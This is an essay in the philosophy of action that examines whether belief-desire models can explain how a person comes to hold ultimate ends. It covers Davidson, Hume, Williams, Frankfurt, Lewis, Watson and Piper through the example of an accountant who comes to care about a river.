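# Can belief-desire models explain how agents adopt ultimate ends, and what does this mean for designing rational agents?

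## What does the belief-desire model say, and what is an ultimate end?

The belief-desire model is a theory of intentional action. Its central claim is that a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes an action and makes it intelligible. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants a newspaper and believes that the kiosk opposite sells them. Philosophers often call the model Humean, after David Hume, and PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes the Humean theory as, roughly, the claim that motivation always requires desire. Many people who have never read Hume explain each other's actions in the same way. In *Belief & Desire*, a book-length defence of the model, Petersson (2000) offered to bet that at least half of people without philosophical training would roughly agree with it if asked, though his evidence came from his children, friends and undergraduates.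 Engineers also use these terms for programs that store beliefs, desires and intentions, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention.

All these explanations start from desires that the agent already has. But people also come to want new things, and they want some of them, such as a craft or a cause, for their own sake. It is harder to say whether a belief and a desire can explain that kind of change.

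An accountant moves to a town where she knows nobody and joins a volunteer group that clears rubbish from the river. She joins to meet people and has no interest in the river itself. Some years later, she cares about the river for its own sake. She reads the water-quality reports, writes to the council about a sewage outfall, and would go to the river alone if the group folded.

### The primary reason

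The model easily explains her first Saturday. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard version in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", now the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. The accountant has a pro attitude towards doing things that give her company, and she believes that joining the clean-up will do so.

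Davidson used "pro attitude" broadly, to cover urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, lifelong character traits and passing fancies. Having a pro attitude toward an action does not imply approving of it. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never think it worth doing. Most later writers call all of these attitudes "desires". Tolvanen (2019) points out in *Intentions in tension* that, in this broad sense, a person can desire to clean the toilet without any appetite for it.

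Two conditions give the theory its structure:

- **C1.** A primary reason for an action, under a given description, consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that this action, so described, has the property.
- **C2.** The primary reason causes the action.

A desire explains an action only under a given description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. Wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, on her first Saturday, the accountant makes the river a little cleaner in the course of meeting people. But she foresees this, so her case is closer to one that Ferrero raised as a difficulty in *Intention*, a survey of Davidson's views. An electrician turns on a bulb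 to test the circuit, knowing that the room will light up but not caring whether it does. Ferrero thought Davidson had left open whether she lights the room intentionally. Either way, the electrician does not light the room for the sake of light, just as the accountant does not yet clean the river for the sake of the river.

C2 was the controversial part. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Influenced by the later Wittgenstein, they held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. When we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn, for example, we see the movement as part of a familiar pattern of rules and practices. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but objected that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it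 for that reason.

Suppose the accountant had also promised her sister that she would exercise more, and knew that hauling tyres out of a river is exercise. Either the promise or her wish for company would make sense of her joining. If she joined only for the company, something must make that true. Davidson proposed that her wish for company caused her to join and the promise did not. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observed that the main argument for this view is the lack of any real alternative. That is a reasonable way to argue, but the argument would fail if someone found an alternative.

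Critics also objected that causation requires laws, and that no law connects wanting company with joining river clean-ups. Davidson replied that he could be certain a rock had broken a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows. A causal claim requires that some law exist, but no one has to be able to state that law, and it need not be expressed in terms of rocks and windows.

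A harder problem is how the reason must cause the action. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that letting go would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They fit what happened and caused it, but he did not let go intentionally. So C1 and C2 are at most necessary conditions. The reason must cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

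Davidson later changed his mind about intentions too. In 1963 he had hoped to manage without treating them as separate states of mind, but a man can intend to build a squirrel house and never start, which leaves no action for his reasons to explain. In the essay "Intending" Davidson therefore distinguished two kinds of judgement. A desire corresponds to a *prima facie* judgement, such as that eating something is desirable in so far as it is sweet. The same sweet may be poisonous, so this judgement doesn't settle whether to eat it. An intention is an unconditional or "all-out" judgement that an action is desirable, in light of everything the agent believes about how things will go. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, read this as the end of Davidson's attempt to reduce intentions to beliefs and desires, and that seems right. For the accountant, the change adds a step between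 wanting company and turning up at the river, but it doesn't explain her wants.

### How desires differ from beliefs

The usual way to tell desires from beliefs is by "direction of fit", an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that John Searle later named. In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list does not match the man's basket, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the shopping list because the world should come to fit them, and beliefs are like the record because they should fit the world.

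Petersson doubted that direction of fit explains much. He pointed out that fit is symmetrical, since if a shoe fits a foot, the foot also fits the shoe. Fit has a direction only when somebody has a purpose. Normally we change the shoe to fit the foot, but in the Grimms' version of Cinderella the stepsisters cut pieces off their feet to fit the shoe. If direction presupposes a goal, it cannot explain what having a goal is. Causation doesn't supply the direction either, because the world affects both our beliefs and our desires, and both affect what we do.

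The philosopher Michael Smith tried to state the difference without the metaphor. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose her to bring *p* about. This is true of most beliefs and desires. Hope is a harder case, because people stop hoping for something once they see that it has not happened, but until then hope can move them to act. Petersson allowed that Smith could probably deal with hope by treating it as a compound of desire and belief. He put more weight on another case, in which we know that a campaigner has a passionate view about whether the law should permit patents on genes, and we see her do nothing. She may want the patents and believe the law permits them, or want them banned and believe the law bans them. Her inactivity fits both explanations, so we need to know more about her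 mind before we can say what she wants.

Others go further. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list world-to-mind fit as one of the dogmas. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that desires are a kind of belief, and argues that this is compatible with a difference in direction of fit. If that is right, the accountant's new desire is a new belief about what she has reason to do, and asking how she acquired it means asking how she formed that belief.

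The rough contrast is good enough for most purposes, but it does not imply instrumentalism, the view that reason can criticise our choice of means but never our ultimate ends. People may draw that conclusion because a desire does not have to match anything in the world. Petersson wrote that instrumentalism is a norm about criticism that usually accompanies the belief-desire model but is not part of its account of how motivation works. Someone can accept everything Davidson said about action in 1963 and still think that people reason about what to want.

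### Ultimate ends, and how people come by them

An ultimate end is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental end is something she wants because she believes it will help bring about another end. The same thing can be both. In her fifth year the accountant wants a clean river for its own sake, and she is also glad that it keeps the group going. An ultimate end need not be the agent's most important end or a permanent one. The accountant may put her children well ahead of the river, and she may one day lose interest in it.

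A rough test for an ultimate end is to remove the further benefits and see whether the person still wants the thing. If the group disbands and she still goes down to the riverbank, that is evidence, though not proof, that the river has become an ultimate end for her, since she might keep going for a while out of habit.

The model depends on ultimate ends. Davidson suggested that someone who says he did a thing "for no reason" usually means that he had no reason beyond wanting to do it. Petersson counted non-instrumental desires as the fundamental driving forces, which do not rest on any view of how external things are. Explanations by belief and desire stop at such desires. How anyone comes to have one is a separate question. There is also an old worry that if every end needed a further end, the series would never finish.

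To *adopt* an end is to come to hold it through one's own reasoning, choice or effort. People also acquire ends in other ways. Davidson mentioned that he might start wanting a melon just when he sees one. Seeing the melon causes the desire, but he does not reason his way to it or choose it. He made a similar distinction for intentions, noting that "forming" one suggests deliberation or decision, whereas a person may "come to have" one so gradually that she cannot say when it happened.

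The accountant may have adopted her end or merely acquired it. Perhaps one spring she hears that a spill has killed the fish, and is surprised at how upset she is. In that case she had already acquired the end and only then discovered it. Or perhaps she notices that she likes the mornings by the water, asks herself whether the river deserves more of her attention, and sets about learning its history and walking its length until she does care. That looks much more like adoption. Most real cases are probably a mixture. Adoption is the better test of the belief-desire model because it looks like something the agent does, and the model is meant to explain what agents do.

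### Three questions about a new end

"Why does she care about the river?" can be a request for a *causal explanation* of what produced the new end, a *rationalising explanation* of what made it intelligible from her own point of view, or a *justification*, which concerns whether it is a good end to have.

Philosophers already distinguish between explaining an action and justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and which guide her. An earlier entry with the same title gives the example of Galahad, who busies himself with a pointless activity because of false beliefs and "crazy desires". His reasons explain what he does, but nothing justifies it. Davidson claimed that the primary reason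 justifies an action only in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, meaning that from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for the action.

The accountant's wish for company and her belief about the clean-up answer both explanatory questions about the first Saturday. They caused her to join, and they also show what she saw in joining. The central idea of Davidson's theory is that a single belief-desire pair can do both.

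For the new end, the two answers differ. Years of Saturdays, friends who talked about kingfishers, and some pride in the cleared stretch below the bridge could have caused her to adopt it. Even a complete causal account might leave out what she came to see in the river, if anything. Nor would it show that the river is worth caring about, since the same years in worse company might have left her equally devoted to keeping the local rowing club off the water.

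Ferrero listed as a limitation that Davidson's early account leaves out the deliberation that may come before a person acquires a pro attitude. The obvious way to fill this gap is to look for an earlier desire and a related belief. The accountant wanted friends, and she may have believed that the regulars warm to people who love the river. This would explain why she acted keen, and even why she wanted the river clean as an instrumental end, a means to being liked. It would not explain what reason she saw for wanting the river clean even if nobody liked her for it. If her wish for friends did eventually produce real love of the river, it may have caused that change without being her reason for it, much as the climber's wish loosened his grip.

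The model easily explains her later Saturdays. She wants the river clean and believes that hauling out tyres will help. But this explanation takes the new desire as given, so it cannot also explain how she came to have it.

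## Why can means-end reasoning not supply an ultimate end?

We often explain a new desire the way we explain an action, by finding an older desire that it serves. The accountant came to want waders because she wanted to reach the tyres in deep water. Aristotle and Hume each gave a reason to think that an explanation of this kind, however long, can't account for her wanting the river clean for its own sake.

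In the first appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume calls avoiding pain an ultimate end. The man might instead have said that he needs his health to work, that work brings in money, and that money buys pleasure, but he could give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Aristotle had made the same point in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.2, where he wrote that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on forever and our desire would be empty and vain.

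We can set out the argument like this:

1. When an agent reaches an end by means-end reasoning, she wants it because she believes it will help to bring about another end.
2. She wants that other end either for its own sake or for the sake of a further end.
3. A series of ends, each wanted only for the sake of the next, cannot go on forever or circle back to its start.
4. So if she wants anything, she wants something for its own sake.
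5. Means-end reasoning did not lead her to want it for its own sake, because such reasoning only leads her to want things for the sake of other things.

Means-end reasoning can lead an agent to want something as a means to something else she wants, but it cannot make her want it for its own sake. In her first year, the accountant wants the tyres out so that the stretch below the bridge will be clear, she wants it clear so that the regulars will like her, and she wants them to like her because she hates being alone. By the fifth year, she cares about the river for its own sake, and means-end reasoning could not have produced that change.

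Step 5 follows from step 1 without the regress, which adds that there must be some ultimate ends. So someone who rejects step 3 still has to accept that means-end reasoning never produces one.

Step 3 is nevertheless plausible. An infinite chain would need infinitely many ends, and a person is unlikely to have that many. A circle is easier to imagine. Suppose the accountant wants the river clean only so that the group will thrive, and wants the group to thrive only so that the river will be clean. Then she should not mind losing both at once, since each mattered only for the sake of the other. If she would mind, she wants at least one for its own sake.

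*Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox, 2020) examines the thesis that an instrumental desire is partly made up of the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. If that is right, an instrumental desire cannot outlive its original purpose. The accountant's early desire for a clean river could not survive the loss of her wish to be liked, because that wish was part of it. If she still wanted a clean river afterwards, that would be a different desire and would need a separate explanation.

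### What does not follow

Aristotle then wrote of "the chief good", and critics have accused him of reasoning that because each chain of means and ends stops somewhere, all chains must stop in the same place. Whether or not he made that mistake, the argument allows for many ultimate ends. The accountant's could include the river, her children and avoiding pain.

Ultimate ends can still have explanations. Hume's man can't give a further purpose for hating pain, but a physiologist could explain a good deal about why he hates it. Upbringing and habit can explain other ultimate ends, and the accountant's may come from a Saturday habit kept up for years.

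Ultimate ends may still be open to reason, even though means-end reasoning cannot supply them. People often cite Aristotle for the opposite view, because he wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3 that we deliberate about what contributes to ends and not about ends themselves. His example is a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal. But this describes a doctor at work, who may have thought hard at eighteen about whether to go into medicine. Some readers add that Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about is broader than "means" and also covers working out what an end consists in.

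The same regress arises for beliefs. The accountant believes that sewage is getting into the river because of the laboratory's figures, and she trusts the figures because she believes the laboratory is competent. Foundationalists hold that such chains stop at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as the belief that the water looks brown. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a system, rather than in a line. Infinitists accept an endless series, provided that a further reason is always available. Few foundationalists would conclude that her belief about the brown water is beyond criticism, since she might be wearing tinted glasses. An end that serves no further end might likewise be open to criticism.

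One weakness in the comparison is that the belief that the water looks brown is correct only if the water does look brown, but it isn't obvious what would make a desire for a clean river correct. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (2.3.3), Hume held that nothing could. He argued that a passion is an "original existence" that doesn't represent anything, so it can't conflict with the truth. We can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when we choose the wrong means to satisfy it. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. That conclusion depends on his view of what passions are, and the regress does not establish it.

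### Desire out, desire in

Hume's followers make a more general claim, which covers every sort of reasoning. Wallace (2006), in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish edition of a 1990 paper, named it the "desire-out, desire-in" principle. If a process of reasoning produces a desire, we can always trace it back to another desire that went in. The reasoning may pass through beliefs about what is worth doing, but on the Humean view the most basic of these depend on what the agent already wants for its own sake, and reasoning cannot explain or justify wanting that. (Some Humeans start instead from desires about one's own desires.)

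Michael Smith gives the best-known argument for this picture. Anyone who acts intentionally is aiming at something, and aiming at something has the direction of fit of a desire. So there is a desire behind every intentional action.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that much but denied that it helps Hume. Someone who pursues a goal desires it, but she may have reached that desire by reasoning. Nagel called such desires "motivated" and contrasted them with desires like hunger, which simply come over us. Wallace noticed that this distinction leaves out most desires. A desire for fairness acquired in childhood, for example, neither came over someone like thirst nor resulted from a decision. He therefore redefined a motivated desire as one that the agent has because she thinks its object desirable, where other attitudes of hers support that thought and explain why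 she has it.

Wallace's main example is a man called Wotan, who wants to go shopping because he wants to eat and believes there is no food in the house. This fits Hume's view, since the reasoning starts from a desire to eat. But suppose a woman sees that she could relieve a stranger's pain, concludes that doing so would be desirable, and therefore wants to do it. On one reading of Nagel, she can go straight from the fact about the pain to the conclusion, without an earlier desire. Wallace argues that a desire may be present when we act either because the reasoning began with it or because the reasoning ended with it, and that Smith's argument does not establish which. He does not try to prove that the woman's inference is sound.

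Smith also argued that having a motivated desire means having it for a reason, that having a reason means having an end, and that having an end means desiring something. Wallace replied that this argument would also apply to beliefs, since we have reasons for them too, yet an accountant can infer a leak from a laboratory's figures without wanting anything. Smith needed to show that reasons *for desires* must include desires, which is the principle under dispute.

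A Humean can always reply that the woman must have had a standing desire to relieve suffering. That may be true, but the reply is a little too easy, because the standing desire may just be another way of describing how she reasons. In Nagel's comparison with logic, someone who regularly infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" presumably believes that the inference is valid, but whatever explains that reasoning also explains the belief. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* argues that tracing every motivated desire to an earlier one also forces Humeans to attribute some rather unlikely desires to people.

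Suppose the accountant learns that a rare fish spawns only in her river, concludes that the river matters, and comes to care about it. If she used to give money to protect otters and orchids, she probably already wanted to protect rare things. But if she had thrown away every conservation leaflet she ever received, we would be inventing that desire to save the theory.

On the other hand, the rationalist has to explain why the secretary of the rowing club can learn about the same fish and feel nothing. The Humean can say that the two simply started with different desires, but the rationalist may have to say that the secretary has reasoned badly. That is easier to believe about someone indifferent to a stranger's pain than about someone indifferent to a fish. So I would not call the principle refuted, though its defenders have assumed it more often than they have argued for it.

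### The case for instrumentalism

Instrumentalists can do without much of this. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defended a moderate version of the doctrine with two cases. In the first, a man wants to be rid of a toothache. Only aspirin would work, and taking it would interfere with nothing else he cares about, yet he does not think it advisable to take one. Something has gone wrong with his thinking. In the second, a man correctly believes that an aspirin would fulfill none of his past, present or future desires. If he asks why he should take one, we have nothing to tell him. The cases suggest that reasons depend on desires. Fehige added that it would be presumptuous to build approval of collecting stamps, but not of collecting coins, into a theory of rationality.

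For Fehige, to desire something is, very roughly, to be disposed to feel pleased when one pictures it fully while sober, awake and undistracted. The desire need not be for pleasure. If he were pleased in this way to picture flowers growing on his grave, he would count as wanting them there. He then argued that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled. Since it is irrational to do less than what one believes is best for oneself, it is rational to do what one believes will best fulfil one's desires.

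On this view, ultimate ends are not fixed. A smoker has good reason to get rid of his desire for cigarettes, and a man whose love will never be returned has good reason to get over it, because other desires would leave them less frustrated. Fehige challenged his opponents to find a case in which reason recommends changing a desire even though the change doesn't promise more fulfilment. If someone objects that a desire came from a drug or a failure of imagination, Fehige can answer that it was never a desire in his sense.

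This gives the accountant a reason to start caring about the river, since she will spend her Saturdays there anyway and would get more out of them if she cared. But it is an odd reason, because it concerns the benefits of caring and not the river itself. If she came to care *because of the river*, Fehige has not yet explained what her reason was.

Fehige might answer that she discovered what she had wanted all along. He argued that picturing something fully reveals our desires and does not reshape them. If taking a proper look at a thing could end my desire for it, it is hard to see in what sense I ever wanted *that thing*. This is persuasive for a desire that vanishes on inspection, but less so for one that takes five years to develop. Suppose that on her first Saturday the accountant had pictured a clean river as fully as she could. If the thought would have pleased her for its own sake,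 she already had the end. If it would not have, she later changed, and no definition of desire can make that change a discovery. Fehige might reply that she couldn't picture the river *fully* until she had learnt to notice what the regulars noticed, but then picturing it "fully" already requires much of the change that he would call a discovery.

Other defenders of instrumentalism have tried to show that we only appear to reason about ultimate ends. *Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* argues that some of this apparent reasoning is really about means to ultimate ends, or about what counts as part of one. By contrast, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation attacking instrumentalism, suggests that the doctrine is dominant mostly because few alternatives have been clearly described. One alternative it offers is that we can find out what is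 desirable in itself by attending to pleasure. If the accountant is surprised by how much she enjoys the mornings by the water, she may take this as evidence that they are desirable in themselves. An instrumentalist would say that she has found a new means to pleasure. One way to test this is to offer her something equally pleasant instead and see whether she takes it.

### Must reason be able to move us?

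Many people become instrumentalists because they think that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and conclude that it cannot require anyone to have a particular end. In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard distinguished doubts about *content*, or whether principles of reason can tell us what to do or pursue, from doubts about *motivation*, or whether reason could move us to do it. She argued that doubts about motivation depend on doubts about content, so they cannot be used to establish them. She agreed that a reason must be able to motivate us, but only in so far as we are rational. People who are enraged, exhausted or grieving often fail to respond to good reasons.

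Means-end reasoning shows that a person can fail to act on a reason she has. Suppose an accountant wants to avoid a fine and knows that she must file her own tax return by Friday, but spends the week reorganising her bookshelves. We say that she is being irrational, not that the deadline gave her no reason to file. If some principle of reason required us to care about other people's pain, we could say the same about those who don't. To show that there is no such principle, a sceptic has to argue about its content, because people could be unmoved by it even if it existed.

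Wallace thought this was a little hasty. Rationalists claim that principles of reason *explain* why rational people want what they want, and Smith's argument from goal-directedness seemed to rule that out in advance. After rejecting that argument, Wallace accepted Korsgaard's conclusion. I accept it too, but it only removes an obstacle and doesn't establish even one ultimate end that reason requires. It also doesn't undermine Fehige's view that rationality is an ideal, and that if we fail to live up to it, that is "too bad for us, not for the ideal." He and Korsgaard disagree about the content of the ideal.

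Korsgaard later took the argument further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, contending that unless some principle directs us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to them. If so, instrumentalists have undermined the one requirement they wanted to keep, that we take the means to our ends. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) saw a related tension in how we think about people who pursue ends they don't themselves consider worthwhile. An arsonist who knows that arson is vile and forgets the matches seems to have made a mistake, yet it is strange to say that he ought to have brought them.

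A Humean can answer at least part of this. Nagel asked why thirst should ever make someone put a coin in a slot, and rationalists suggested that reason has to supply the connection. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replied that desire already includes the connection, because desiring an end means being motivated to bring it about, and therefore being motivated towards whatever one believes to be the means. If Finlay is right, we need no further principle to explain why wanting company took the accountant to the river. But this explains her motivation, and Korsgaard was asking what makes the means *required*.

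### Williams on deliberation

Bernard Williams defended a view close to Hume's but with a much richer idea of deliberation. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1980) he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her "subjective motivational set" could motivate her to do it. The set includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things. Desires that rest on false beliefs don't give her reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to mix tonic with the liquid in front of him if, unknown to him, it is petrol.

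Williams thought that finding means was only one part of deliberation. We also work out how to fit several projects into a week, decide which of two conflicting things matters more to us, and ask what would make for an entertaining evening. When someone imagines a plan concretely, she may lose her desire for it, or she may see a new possibility and start to want it. Deliberation can therefore both add to and remove from a person's set of motives.

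Suppose the clean-up moves to the morning when the accountant sings in a choir. In deciding which she would miss more, she may come to value the river in a way she didn't before. Or suppose the group is about to fold, and she imagines walking upstream by herself at seven in the morning next spring and finds that she wants to. The walk need not be a means to anything. Her reasoning began with motives she already had, such as her fondness for those mornings and her distress when the fish died, so a Humean can still say that it began with desires. But the new desire doesn't have to serve those earlier ones. The "desire-out, desire-in" principle could therefore be true even if people sometimes reason their way to ultimate ends.

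It's less clear that imagining the walk counts as reasoning. Seeing a melon was enough to make Davidson want it, and picturing one could presumably do the same, without any thought about what is good about melons. Williams admitted that the boundaries of rational deliberation are vague. To adopt the end, rather than just come to have it, the accountant probably has to see something in the walk that makes it worth wanting.

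Williams also rejected "external" reasons, which would apply to a person whatever was in her motivational set. He argued that someone who came to believe she had such a reason would be believing that she would be motivated if she deliberated rationally, which assumes that deliberation can produce a motive without starting from one. Wallace replied with another comparison to belief. When we come to think there is reason to draw a conclusion, we normally grasp a particular reason, such as that it follows from things we already accept, and don't just think that a rational person would draw it. Perhaps the accountant could likewise grasp something about the river that gives her reason to care for it, whatever she cared about before. Williams saw no grounds for thinking that this could happen, but he did not show that it couldn't.

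## Do desires about desires stop the regress?

In her third year, the accountant likes the mornings by the water, but she notices that she cares less about the river than the regulars do. When sewage gets into it, they are miserable for days, while she forgets about it by Sunday lunch. She wishes she cared as they do. Her wish is a desire about a desire, and some Humeans hope that such desires can stop the regress, which means-end reasoning cannot do. A means is justified by a further end, but perhaps a desire that the agent herself approves of needs no further justification.

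### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of desires about desires in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that moves an agent to act, or would move her if she acted. An agent has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

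He illustrated the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might make sure he couldn't get any once the craving began. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, and he can have it without yet wanting the drug. A second-order volition requires an existing first-order desire. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out must already want to concentrate.

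Frankfurt then described three addicts. They have the same physiological craving, and none of them can resist it.

- The *unwilling addict* wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, so he fights the craving, and he always loses.
- The *wanton addict* may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He can think hard about where to buy the drug. He never considers whether he wants the craving to move him.
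- The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

The unwilling addict *identifies* with his desire to refrain by forming a second-order volition. He makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving, so he can intelligibly complain that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his. The willing addict has no such complaint. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but he has made the craving his own and may be responsible for what he does.

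Frankfurt reserved the word "person" for creatures with second-order volitions. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since an adult without such volitions would surely still be a person. Frankfurt admitted that his usage was somewhat arbitrary, and his account of identification doesn't depend on it.

By her fifth year, the accountant has two desires that bring her to the riverbank. She cares about the river, and she enjoys hearing people praise the stretch she cleared. If she wants to be moved by her concern for the river and is a little ashamed of enjoying the praise, Frankfurt would say that she identifies with that concern. Davidson's notion of a primary reason doesn't capture this distinction, because either desire, with a suitable belief, would explain equally well why she goes on Saturday.

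### Lewis on valuing

David Lewis (2009) used the same structure in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, where he proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. Valuing differs from desiring, since the unwilling addict desires the drug but does not value it. Lewis then defined a value, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On his account of valuing, the accountant already values a clean river in her third year, when she has little desire for one, because she wants to have that desire.

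Frankfurt's doctor is an awkward case for Lewis, because he wants to want the drug but sees nothing valuable in it. A defender could answer that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, and that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake. This explains the doctor's case, but it means the accountant must want, for its own sake, to care about the river. That is an ultimate end too, so we would need to know how she acquired it.

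### Regress and arbitrariness

According to Frankfurt, one desire is more truly an agent's own than another because she has a higher-order desire in its favour. Must that higher-order desire also be her own?

If the second-order desire must itself be the agent's own, there is a regress. The accountant's concern for the river is her own because she wants that concern to move her. That want is her own only if she has a third-order desire in favour of it, which needs a fourth, and so on. In this regress each desire needs a higher-order desire to endorse it, whereas in the means-end regress each end served a further end. No ordinary person has more than a few levels of higher-order desire.

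If the higher-order desire need not be the agent's own, the series can stop, but then it is arbitrary to let that desire settle anything. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having them without caring which won. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so including them in a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them a special place. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson wrote that higher-order desires have no special "authority" unless the agent identifies with them in turn. He also asked about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to like their lot. They might want to have exactly the desires that move them, yet we hesitate to call those desires their own.

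The regress objection and the objection that higher-order desires lack special authority call for different answers. If an agent had an endless series of desires, each approving of the one below it, the regress would do her no harm, but each one would still be just a desire. If she had no desires above the third level, the series would end, but we still wouldn't know why the top desire should decide what she really wants.

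In "Valuing: Desiring or Believing?" (1992), Michael Smith argued that Lewis was arbitrary in identifying valuing with second-order desiring. If valuing is a kind of desiring, plain desiring and third-order desiring seem equally good candidates, which suggests that none of the three is right.

Third-order desires aren't hard to imagine, which counts against dismissing them as too rare to matter. Suppose the accountant wants to spend Saturday in bed but wishes she wanted to be at the river. She is also tired of always wishing to be a better person, and would like to stop. Lewis's proposal implies that she values being at the river, not staying in bed, because her wish to want the river is second-order. But her wish to stop is third-order, and someone could just as well take that as the better guide, so counting levels doesn't tell us what she values.

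Smith concluded that valuing is a kind of believing. He had already found a related regress in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared. Suppose someone judges an option desirable and says, "So what?" We might add a desire to do what is desirable. But if that desire comes from deliberation, it must go with a further judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and she can say "So what?" to that as well. Smith answered that judging an option desirable normally brings some desire for it, and that a person in whom this fails, through depression or exhaustion for example, is to that extent irrational. This avoids the regress, but Smith must then explain how a belief could be so closely connected with a desire, which Humeans usually treat as a separate state of mind.

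### Watson's values and Piper's reply

Watson's own solution was to treat valuing and desiring as different sources of motivation, as Plato had, rather than look for a special kind of desire. He described a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no merit in doing so, not even merit that other considerations outweigh, though for that moment she wants to do it. A squash player who is losing badly may likewise want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson identified a person's values with the ends and principles that she would put forward, when calm and honest with herself, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that her values, and the judgements she bases on them, determine what she does.

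These judgements are usually about what to do, not about the agent's own desires. Watson thought that people first ask which course of action is most worth taking, and that they often come to value options they had not wanted before. This describes the accountant better than Frankfurt's view does. When she asks whether the river deserves more of her attention, she is thinking about the river, not about which of her motives she should act on. Watson also offered an explanation of why values have an authority that mere desires lack. A person can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of her other values. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint left from which to judge anything.

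In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper thought that Frankfurt and Watson both remained too close to Hume, and she drew two consequences from a regress that nothing stops. The first is a failure of *self-evaluation*. Whatever desires someone commits herself to will look arbitrary when she reflects on them, so she can't fully identify with any, and no action can fully express who she is. The second is *moral paralysis*, an inability to commit oneself to any action without reservation. This differs from being torn between two impulses, because even someone with a single impulse would have to doubt whether it was worth acting on. Charles Taylor, as Piper read him, accepted endless re-evaluation as part of being authentic. Piper instead argued that people often do act decisively and on principle, so the Humean picture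 must misdescribe them.

Piper's argument from paralysis is too quick. The accountant could ask every Saturday whether she wants to want to care about the river, but on most Saturdays she puts on her waders without asking. Piper might say that people can act like this because something better than desire has settled the matter, but habit or a shortage of time would explain it just as well. The failure of self-evaluation is harder to dismiss, because someone who does ask the question wants an answer, even if most people don't ask.

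Piper then argued that Watson had only moved the regress from desires to values. A person can call a life "defensible" when it is not. Someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon may calmly put that forward as the heart of a good life, and Piper saw nothing in Watson's account to rule this out. We can still ask what reason he has for holding this value. Piper added that if reason and appetite are independent sources of motivation, it is an open question which of them an agent identifies with on a given occasion, and a further question which she *should* identify with.

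Watson could fairly reply that he was explaining free action, and that a man whose considered values include howling at the moon howls freely. For that purpose the man's standpoint has to be his own, but it need not be correct. Piper's argument does succeed against anyone who hopes that Watson's account will *justify* an ultimate end. Her point about the two sources also has some force against his theory of freedom, and Watson later gave ground here, accepting in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) that people can fully embrace an action they don't judge best. For example, someone who dances until four in the morning before a day of audits may fully embrace dancing while thinking it a mistake.

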